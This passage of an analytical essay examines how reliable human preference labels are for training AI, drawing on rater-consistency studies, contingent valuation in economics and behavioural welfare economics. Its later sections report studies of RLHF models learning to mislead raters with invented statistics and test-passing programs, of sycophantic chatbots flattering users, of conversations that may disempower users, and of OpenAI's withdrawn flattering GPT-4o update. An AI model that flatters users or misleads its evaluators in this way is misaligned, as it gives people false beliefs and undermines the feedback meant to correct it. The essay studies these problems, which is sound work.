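Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattentive raters did not cause the conflicts. PluriHarms excluded the eight people who failed any of three attention checks. The remaining raters gave clearly harmful test requests an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7. Inattention, they argue, should have affected these easy requests as well as the reworded ones.

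The third equivalent pair supports this reply. It asks harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives went to university and what they studied. Only 5 per cent of raters gave answers more than 30 points apart on this pair, compared with 24 per cent for the reactor pair and 22 per cent for the security pair. Random clicking would have produced large differences on all three, so it probably explains only a small part of the conflicts.

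People may still have been skimming the requests. The median participant finished 60 survey questions and about 160 requests in 65 minutes, which leaves less than half a minute for each request. A tired rater can see at a glance that a question about university degrees is harmless, but can't judge a technical request about boron levels so quickly. Skimming would produce this pattern of good performance on easy requests and conflicts on hard ones. The attention checks, which asked people to choose a rating in a stated range, would catch only skimmers who skipped the instruction entirely.

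### Whether the errors average out

Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise, and that random errors cancel when enough people give ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better noise models could help, but reply that the errors they found are systematic and depend on factors such as wording and task design, so a model would have to represent those patterns explicitly.

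Their results show that averaging removes some wording effects but not others. For the security pair, many people gave the two versions very different ratings, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the differences went in both directions and almost cancelled. For the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so raters judged the request about 15 points more harmful on average with the first wording. Adding more raters would measure that difference more precisely but wouldn't remove it. A developer can tell whether averaging removes a wording effect only by trying more than one wording.

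### What happens when a developer drops inconsistent raters

A developer who finds that some raters contradict themselves may want to remove them. To study the effect of this, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency, one that doesn't need similar pairs. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared two quantities for each rater:

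inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random group of that rater's scores

The ratio is near 0 when the scores within a theme are nearly the same, and near 1 when they vary as much as scores picked at random.

Raters with ratios below the median rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other raters did. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters, counting a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. They also report in their appendix that verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 per cent) when panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these 28 changes equal 18.7 per cent of 150, which may be the source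 of the 18.6 per cent figure. Dropping half the raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so part of the effect may be unrelated to consistency.

More seriously, a high ratio needn't involve any contradiction. Two hypothetical raters, Nina and Omar, score requests about self-harm and money. Half the requests in each theme are harmless and half are dangerous. Nina gives every request about self-harm 90 and every request about money 30, without looking at the details. Omar gives dangerous requests 90 and harmless ones 10, whatever the theme. Nina's ratio is 0, because her scores never vary within a theme. Omar's is about 1, the level that Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The filter would keep Nina and drop Omar, although only Omar's scores distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

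Nina's average score is 60 and Omar's is 50, so in this example the "consistent" rater is also the stricter one. Something similar could explain the 13 points. People who treat whole subjects as dangerous would have lower ratios and higher scores than people who make distinctions within a subject. Or careful raters may notice more harm, in which case the filter would improve the labels. PluriHarms has no independent standard for harm that could settle this. Until someone tests these explanations against each other, a developer who applies the filter can't know whether it removes noise or a more permissive point of view. In either case, a model trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests.

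Developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people, since age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether the filter would improve reward models. When OpenAI filtered the labels in its summarisation project, its reward models generally became less accurate.

Ghafouri and colleagues' cheapest recommendation, which doesn't use the ratio, is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to judge an individual rater, but this seems optimistic. If a rater gives conflicting answers on 4 of 20 repeats, their true rate of conflict could easily be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. Twenty repeats are therefore enough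 to identify the worst raters but not to rank the rest. Pooling all the raters gives a much more precise estimate for the project as a whole. If 100 of the 500 repeats conflict, the overall rate is probably between 17 and 24 per cent. If the items are forced choices between answers and the raters had stable, strict preferences, at least a tenth of the labels on the repeated items must be wrong.

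## Stated preferences as measures of welfare in economics

Economists have tested people's answers against each other for decades because they, too, often have nothing else to check them against. Their most disputed method is contingent valuation, a survey that asks what people would pay for something that has no market price. When an oil spill ruins a fishery, an economist can multiply the lost catch by the price of fish. But a family in Ohio may also care about a bay in Alaska that they will never visit. Economists call the value they place on the bay passive-use value, and they have to ask about it because it doesn't affect what the family buys. The answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose or pay, not what they actually choose or pay.

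### From an oil spill to a damages figure

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alaska paid for a survey to estimate the lost passive-use value. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey. The team spent 18 months on the questionnaire, running six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75.2 per cent.

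Interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute interview giving respondents information. They said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. They then described a programme that would prevent a second such spill over the next ten years by having two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the Sound. Each household would pay a one-time extra federal tax. The interviewer named an amount, chosen at random from four, and asked whether the respondent would vote for the programme. The share who said yes was 67 per cent at $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120.

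A second question raised the amount for people who had said yes and lowered it for everyone else. If someone accepted $30 and refused $60, the most they would pay was presumably somewhere between the two. Carson and colleagues fitted a curve to these ranges and found a median of about $30. They multiplied this by the roughly 91 million English-speaking households and got $2.8 billion.

The median is the highest tax that half of households would support. But to compensate everyone, a court would need the total loss, which is the average multiplied by the number of households. The average is higher than the median because a few households would pay a lot. If every household is assumed to be at the bottom of its range, the average is $53.60 and the total is $4.87 billion. One of the fitted curves gives an average of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion. The estimated 8.8 per cent of households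 that would pay more than $250 contribute at least 0.088 × $250, or $22, to the average. That is about two fifths of the $53.60, so the total depends heavily on whether a small group meant what they said about a large tax.

Exxon spent more than $2 billion on spill response and restoration and settled with Alaska and the federal government for another $1 billion in damages and restitution, so no court ruled on the survey. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) contrasts the survey's result with an estimate of only $4 million for lost recreation in the Sound. Nearly all of the public's estimated loss therefore came from survey answers that nobody could check against behaviour.

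Two years later, another organisation put the same questionnaire to a new national sample and got almost identical estimates. This is good evidence that the survey was reliable but little evidence that it was valid, because a question that leads people to exaggerate would probably do so both times.

### The conditions set by the NOAA panel

Exxon sponsored research that concluded contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules for oil-spill damages, then asked for advice from a panel of five economists and a survey researcher, chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), the panel accepted that there is usually no outside evidence to check passive-use values against. So it wanted the survey answers to be consistent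 with one another, which it called "the least we would need" for some confidence that they reflected anything real.

The panel recommended random samples and, usually, face-to-face interviews. It wanted surveys to ask people to vote on a stated cost, as the Alaska survey had, rather than ask for the most they would pay. People rarely have to put a price on a natural place such as a bay, and they can name an enormous sum to make a point without having to pay it. The panel also wanted interviewers to remind respondents of similar places that remain undamaged and of other things they could do with the money, let them decline to vote, and ask them to explain their vote. When in doubt, it said, researchers should choose the design that gives a lower value.

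The panel would judge a survey unreliable if it had any of five faults:

- Many people refused to take part or to answer the main question.
- The values responded too little to the size of the damage.
- Respondents didn't understand the task.
- They didn't believe that the environment would fully recover.
- Nobody asked them to explain their votes, or their explanations mentioned neither the cost nor the value of the programme.

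Several of these conditions bring the survey closer to measuring an informed preference. Alaska's interviewers spent almost twenty minutes explaining the facts before asking for a vote, whereas the woman with the bakery plan had to find the mistake about the rent by herself.

But people don't always believe what an interviewer tells them. Carson and colleagues asked respondents afterwards what they had assumed, and used a statistical model to estimate how they would have voted if they had accepted the description. If everyone had expected a second spill to do exactly as much damage as the first, median willingness to pay would have fallen from $30 to $27. If everyone had believed that the escort ships would work, it would have risen to $42. Some respondents had protested that the oil companies should pay, and removing the effect of this protest gave $37. All three corrections together gave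 $48. The standard for these corrections is what someone would pay for the programme as described, but they depend on the model being right about how people's beliefs affected their votes.

Arrow and colleagues concluded that a survey following their guidelines could be the "starting point" for a court, which would weigh it with other evidence. They expected people to overstate what they would pay and saw no mechanical way to correct for it.

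The panel also made a proposal that resembles the use of preference labels. Because market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand, the panel suggested that the government carefully value a few reference spills. Respondents to later surveys could then say whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of those. Like scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, their answers would show where the new spill stood relative to the others, but not whether the dollar values of the reference spills were right.

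### Whether people pay more to save more birds

The panel set its condition about the size of the damage after several studies had found that people would pay little or nothing extra to prevent greater damage. Arrow and colleagues called one of these results "very striking". It came from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Exxon had hired the researchers, who say this did not influence their choice of topics or methods. They asked visitors to two shopping malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migratory birds were dying. Each person read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

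| Birds saved | People | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The three sets of answers showed no statistically significant difference. If people had been paying to save birds, they should have offered noticeably more to save a hundred times as many. Critics of contingent valuation concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend on how many birds are saved.

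The experiment is less precise than this conclusion suggests. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 29 per cent of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because the answer was not a number or the person was protesting against the question. The remaining answers varied so widely that the true difference between the first and last averages could easily lie anywhere from −$21 to $37. In one of their models, the three averages were $81, $80 and $123, and the third differed from the others at the 10 per cent level of significance. They preferred a better-fitting model that showed no significant difference, but noted that its differences would have been significant with samples at least twice as large.

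Carson's more important objection is that the questionnaire also told people that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population, 20,000 were less than 1 per cent, and 200,000 were about 2 per cent. Someone who cares about the survival of the population rather than each bird could sensibly pay the same in all three cases. When Michael Hanemann repeated the experiment with 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the population, people offered significantly more to protect the larger share. Equal payments are therefore an error only if people want to save individual birds, which is something the survey was supposed to find out.

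By 1997, Carson had found 30 experiments in which people offered more money when more was at stake. In two large surveys, one about pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia, respondents valued the larger programme almost twice as much as the smaller one. This is strong evidence that people don't always ignore size, but it doesn't show that they respond to size by the right amount. With a big enough sample, researchers would detect even a one-dollar difference between what people offer for 2,000 birds and for 200,000.

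In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), Diamond and Hausman called for a stricter test, the adding-up test. (This is the economist Jerry Hausman, not the philosopher Daniel Hausman.) Suppose households would pay $50 to clean up one lake and, having paid that, another $20 to clean up a second. Similar households should then pay $70 to clean up both at once. The test requires an exact total but allows the second lake to be worth less than the first. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed it.

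In 2015, Desvousges, Mathews and Train applied the adding-up test to a package of improvements in water quality, using a format designed to encourage truthful answers. Respondents' values for the parts added up to more than their value for the whole package, although other economists have blamed this on poor data. Carson thinks the test is too demanding for respondents, who must imagine that they already have the first improvement and have paid for it. He also cites an experiment in which students failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza. This is a fair defence of surveys, since it suggests they are no worse than ordinary purchases, but it also makes purchases a less secure standard for checking surveys.

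### What people say they would pay and what they pay

Researchers can compare what people say they would pay with what people pay when given the chance. In a Montana study that Arrow and colleagues discuss, researchers asked one group what they would contribute to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawned, and asked another group to actually contribute. More people in the first group offered money, but the amounts per contributor were similar in the two groups, so the exaggeration seems to have come mostly from people who would have given nothing if asked for real money.

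Even for an ordinary product, researchers can disagree about whether stated preferences match purchases. In a 1987 experiment with strawberries, researchers found no significant difference between what people said they would buy and what they bought. Diamond, Hausman and two colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the survey overestimated demand, sometimes by as much as 50 per cent.

James Murphy and colleagues combined the results of 28 studies in 2005. Carson reports that the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and that a few very large ratios pulled the average higher. Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu analysed many more studies in 2018 and again found that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Dividing every answer by 1.35 would not correct for this, because the proportion by which people exaggerate varies too much between surveys.

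Carson doubts that these comparisons apply to good surveys. In many of the experiments, researchers stressed that participants' answers would have no effect. Respondents who think a survey may influence the government, and that they would have to pay the tax, have no reason to vote against what they want. Requests for donations, as in Montana, create a different incentive. Someone who wants the rivers protected has a reason to promise money so that the charity starts a campaign, and then to let other people pay for it. The gap between what people promise and what they pay then reflects strategy rather than confusion, though the survey's estimate of the amount is still wrong.

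Carson also cites a 1996 review he wrote with three colleagues, which compared survey values with estimates based on behaviour. Economists can estimate the value of a fishing lake from how far people travel to it, for example, or the value of clean air from house prices. In 616 comparisons, the survey values averaged 89 per cent of the behavioural ones, and the two had a correlation of 0.78. This is good evidence against the view that surveys always inflate values. But Carson notes that published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, which suggests that researchers publish the results they expect. The comparisons also cover things people use, such as lakes and houses, and economists have no such behaviour to compare with surveys of passive-use values.

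Real votes come closer to an independent standard. A few American surveys have used nearly the same wording as a ballot proposition, and according to Carson, *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012) judged their match with the results quite favourable. Researchers usually count "don't know" answers as no votes, which makes the surveys understate support. These comparisons are probably the best outside evidence for contingent valuation. They show that a survey can predict how people vote, but voters can still be wrong about what a programme will do for them.

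### Paying to keep something and being paid to lose it

An oil spill takes away something people already had, so economic theory measures the damage by the smallest compensation they would accept. Surveys nearly always ask what people would pay to prevent the loss, because people tend to demand unrealistic sums in compensation. Arrow and colleagues recommended the payment question because it gives a lower value, so they knowingly chose a measure that is too low by the standard of compensation. Doshi, in *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation*, objects that the payment question is the wrong one in many lawsuits over environmental damage.

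The most someone would pay to keep something and the least they would accept to give it up can differ without anyone making a mistake. A pensioner with $500 to spare can't pay more than $500 to save the view from her window, but she might refuse $50,000 to give it up. Her budget limits only the first amount. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be very large when money can't buy a good substitute for what is lost.

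This can't explain the gap for a coffee mug. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, some participants received a mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others received no mug and chose between a mug and cash at each of a series of prices. Both groups were therefore deciding whether to go home with a mug or money. The median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. The usual explanation is that people feel losing a mug more strongly than gaining one.

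Carson cites a review showing that the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up is about as large in real exchanges as in surveys. Better survey questions are therefore unlikely to remove the gap, and economists still have to decide which of the two amounts measures what the thing is worth to someone.

### Whether some number is better than no number

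In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) concluded that two decades of research had solved none of the method's main problems. People still overstated what they would pay for something, the amount they would pay still differed greatly from the compensation they would accept for losing it, and their answers still varied too little with how much the survey offered. He believes that respondents often have no stable preference and make up an answer on the spot, much like the people with non-attitudes whom Philip Converse described. He would give contingent valuation "zero weight" in public decisions. He would rather have officials work out what it costs to restore the environment, and leave other decisions to the political process.

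He also complains that whenever a study fails a test, supporters blame that study and keep the method. The charge is serious because if supporters call a study bad only when it fails, no evidence could count against contingent valuation. Carson does offer ways to judge a survey apart from its result, such as whether it described a believable policy and whether the researchers tested the questions properly. If both sides applied these criteria before seeing the values, the complaint would no longer hold.

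Carson's main argument is that a cost-benefit analysis that omits passive-use value treats that value as zero, which is unlikely to be right when the public cares about a place. This is a good argument against omitting it, but it doesn't show that a survey's estimate is close to the true value. Restoration costs have a different weakness, because they measure the expense of replacing a marsh and not whether people would have thought the marsh worth the money.

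Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Carson led the economic part of the government's case against Exxon, and Hausman edited the book of research that Exxon sponsored. Other economists have been more cautious. Kling and colleagues gave readers a framework for judging the evidence themselves. Whitehead (2013) described a reply to Hausman that aimed only to show that the debate was still open. The OECD called Hausman's preference for expert valuations controversial.

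American courts consider whether a scientific method can be tested and how often it is wrong. Doshi regards this as the greatest difficulty for contingent valuation. Passive-use values have no independent standard, so nobody can measure the method's error rate.

The method was used in another large study after BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010 and polluted the Gulf of Mexico. Richard Bishop and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2017 that the average household would pay $153 to prevent a similar spill, or $17.2 billion in total. The team included Carson as well as Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the Exxon-funded bird study. Respondents who read about a larger set of injuries offered more to prevent them than those who read about a smaller set. No court tested this survey either, because BP had agreed in 2016 to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, an amount based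 on restoration plans.

Economists use such surveys far more often to assess policies than to calculate damages. In January 2025, the US president ordered the White House budget office to withdraw its 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis and restore the 2003 version. Under the restored guidance, agencies may use stated preferences but should prefer evidence from real choices, other things being equal.

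### What to conclude when choices conflict

Real choices can conflict too, as with the mugs. Behavioural welfare economics is the study of how to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for doing this. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", which are circumstances that may affect a choice but don't change what the person ends up with. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

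Suppose Leah would sell a mug she owns for $7 or more. If she didn't own it and had to choose between the mug and cash, she would take $3 or more.

| Cash on offer | Leah owns the mug | Leah doesn't own it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Keeps the mug | Takes the mug | The mug is better for her |
| $5 | Keeps the mug | Takes the cash | None |
| $8 | Takes the cash | Takes the cash | The cash is better for her |

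An economist who follows the rule would conclude only that the mug is worth between $3 and $7 to her. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting an average of $5, because nothing she did suggests that $5 is the right value.

A single mistaken choice can also stop the rule from ranking two options. Suppose Leah once takes $2 instead of the mug because she thought the experimenter said $20. The economist can no longer conclude that the mug is better for her than $2, even if she chose the mug a hundred times before. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to exclude choices made when someone misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be hit, because they were wrong about the traffic.

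Excluding Leah's $2 choice seems just as easy to justify. She misheard, a recording could prove it, and she would presumably agree that the choice should not count. If the baker cares about her costs, the same argument would exclude her choice of the warm review.

The economist might also want a single price for the mug. Excluding the choices Leah made as an owner gives $3, and excluding those she made as a non-owner gives $7. But she fully understood the options in both situations. An economist who dismisses an owner's attachment as a bias has decided that it should not count towards her welfare. Another could reply that parting with a possession hurts, and exclude the non-owner choices instead. Further facts about Leah's eyesight, hearing or arithmetic would not settle this disagreement, because settling it requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

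Deciding what counts as an ancillary condition raises a similar problem. If Sam finds a joke funnier in whichever answer he reads first, order is part of what he gets, so his two choices don't conflict.

### The rational agent inside the person

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much of behavioural welfare economics assumes, without support, that everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences. Psychology is then supposed to distort those preferences before people act on them, and economists try to "purify" people's choices by removing the distortions.

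Suppose a man, Joe, chooses cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. He might do this even with perfect attention, knowledge and self-control, because he might simply feel more like eating whichever dessert is in front of him. An economist might call one of these choices an error caused by limited attention or weak self-control, but removing those limits wouldn't necessarily make Joe always want the same dessert. Good reasoning can help him get what he wants without giving him a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

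This is a strong objection to economists who exclude choices until the rest form a complete and consistent ranking. It is a much weaker objection to correcting a misunderstanding, since an economist can know that Leah misheard the price without believing there is a rational agent inside her. Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule also withstands the objection, because it lets an economist say that neither of two options is better.

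Sugden thinks economists should stop trying to work out people's true preferences and instead value people's opportunities to get whatever they want, even if their wants are inconsistent. A cafeteria can do this by offering both desserts, but the approach is less helpful to a developer who has to train one model to write one letter.

### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

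Another way to judge a choice is to ask the person how happy they expect it to make them. For a 2012 paper, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones surveyed nearly 2,700 people: patients at a doctor's office, adults reached by telephone and university students. In one question, people compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. They said which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

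People's answers about which option they would choose and which would make them happier matched about 83 per cent of the time. When the answers differed, they often did so in a consistent direction. For example, people were more likely to choose the better-paid job than to expect it to make them happier. Besides their own expected happiness, their expectations about other things, including a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness, helped to explain their choices.

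If welfare is happiness, people who chose the job they expected to make them less happy made a mistake, judging by their own predictions. If a sense of purpose also makes a life go better, some of them may have chosen well. Someone who took a demanding job to support their family may have knowingly given up some of their own welfare for their family's. The survey can't distinguish these cases without a theory of welfare.

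Both answers in that study were hypothetical, but in 2014 the same economists reported on a decision with real consequences. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of the hospital programmes where they hoped to train. The students predicted how happy and how satisfied with life they would be at each one. The trade-offs in their rankings, such as those between prestige and other features, differed substantially from those in their predictions. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than predicted happiness did.

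Neither study followed people to find out how happy they became. A predicted feeling is also a weak check on a choice, because the same false belief can distort both. The woman with the bakery plan didn't know about the rent, so she would probably also have predicted that the warm review would make her happier.

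## What happens when labels are checked against outside evidence

Some researchers have checked people's judgements of AI answers against better evidence than people's predictions of how they will feel. This evidence varies by study and includes an answer key and a survey taken after three weeks of use.

### Three minutes and an answer key

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They measured correctness on two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the other, a model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

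The researchers trained small language models with RLHF and sampled 250 questions for each task. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and showed them the passage and the model's argument. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

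| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Score from a model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading | Score from a model of Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

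Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. In the first row, raters were less accurate after training than random guessing would have been. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't putting in less effort. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and backed by invented statistics that raters found convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed the few tests that raters wrote.

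In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate removed the information needed to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

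Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up in the second row of the table by supplying the full stories, switching to a newer model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The older model or the lack of reasoning must therefore have contributed to the original problem, although Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing text.

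Wen and colleagues said they left out the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, but a weaker one of hiding the story from the model that has to answer the questions, since a developer who wanted correct answers would have no reason to hide it.

The criticism is about how the models came to mislead people, and it doesn't affect the evidence that raters made mistakes. The raters had the full passage, and even before RLHF they approved more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers to the reading questions. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that careful people with little time make many errors, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF increases those errors. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how raters would have judged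 the repaired model. Even if they had still approved 70 per cent of its wrong answers, its higher accuracy would have reduced the wrong answers they approved from about 35 in every hundred answers to about 20.

### Flattering advice

Researchers can't check most personal advice against a correct answer, but they can measure its effect on the person who receives it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people or agree with them too readily. All 2,405 participants lived in the United States.

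In two experiments, participants imagined being someone in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is in the wrong. The forum had voted against that person. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then rated the quality of the advice, how far they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

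| Experiment | Participants | Quality rating | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +9% | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +15% | +43% | −21% |
| Own past conflict | 800 | +9% | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received approval with people who received disapproval. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covered only the experiments in the first and last rows. Neither a machine-like tone nor knowing that an AI had written the reply protected people from the effect on their judgement.

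Participants in the first two experiments rated the approving replies higher, even though those replies contradicted the forum's verdict. The third experiment had no such verdict. Some of its participants may have been right in their original conflict, in which case they were not mistaken to be reluctant to apologise.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or disapproval made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left it out because readers often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering advice with neutral advice in a later experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, flattery had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's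 perspective less. This suggests that disapproval may account for some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

For preference labels, it matters less which kind of reply caused the gap. People gave lower marks to the advice that left them readier to apologise, so a reward model trained on those marks would learn to score such advice lower. Whether that is bad depends on whether those people owed anyone an apology.

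### Three weeks of conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 people to talk briefly with three unlabelled AI systems about a personal matter. One system affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming system, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging system were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

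Someone who wants company after a bad day may sensibly choose a flattering system because it is the easiest to talk to. A developer would be wrong to treat that choice as evidence that the system gives better advice.

In another experiment, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three systems or to no AI. Those with a system discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. After each conversation, users of the flattering system felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and rated the conversation as more helpful. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

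The standard here is people's own account of their social lives, so it depends little on the researchers' views about what a good friendship is. But the difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this comparison only as exploratory. The 500 people who chose between systems were also different from those who took part for three weeks. The results therefore show that most people choose flattery and that flattery may be harmful, but not that it harmed the people who chose it.

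### Ratings from Claude's users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment". A conversation disempowers someone, in their sense, if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. This potential exists when, for example, Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is following them, or writes all of a user's romantic messages.

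An AI classifier rated each kind of potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, it rated the potential for false beliefs as severe in 0.076 per cent, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds were less common.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subjects, so differences between subjects such as programming and relationships don't fully explain it.

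Ratings were also above the baseline when the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. They were well below it when the user seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own. This is probably because people usually don't know when they have adopted a false belief, but do know when they regret an action. The low ratings are partly a result of how these cases were identified, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs.

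In the December sample, 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270, showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. One group of about 50 cases involved people who had sent messages that Claude wrote or helped to write, often to partners or relatives. They later told Claude things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048 per cent, or about 720 conversations. Some of these users ended relationships or lost money because of the belief, and most still held it.

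The regretted messages are the closest this study comes to users correcting their own labels. But someone who got a cold reply has more reason to regret a message than someone who sent the same message and got a warm reply. The count also leaves out people who regretted a message but never told Claude.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, would score disempowering answers higher than others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They then drew groups of these answers and kept the highest-scoring answer from each group. If the model scored disempowering answers higher, larger groups should have yielded more of them, but the rate stayed about the same. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers,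 therefore didn't show the apparent leaning of the users' ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. The prompts were deliberately unusual, and the AI grader sometimes graded answers differently when they seemed equivalent.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an assistant that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI judged this behaviour against its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

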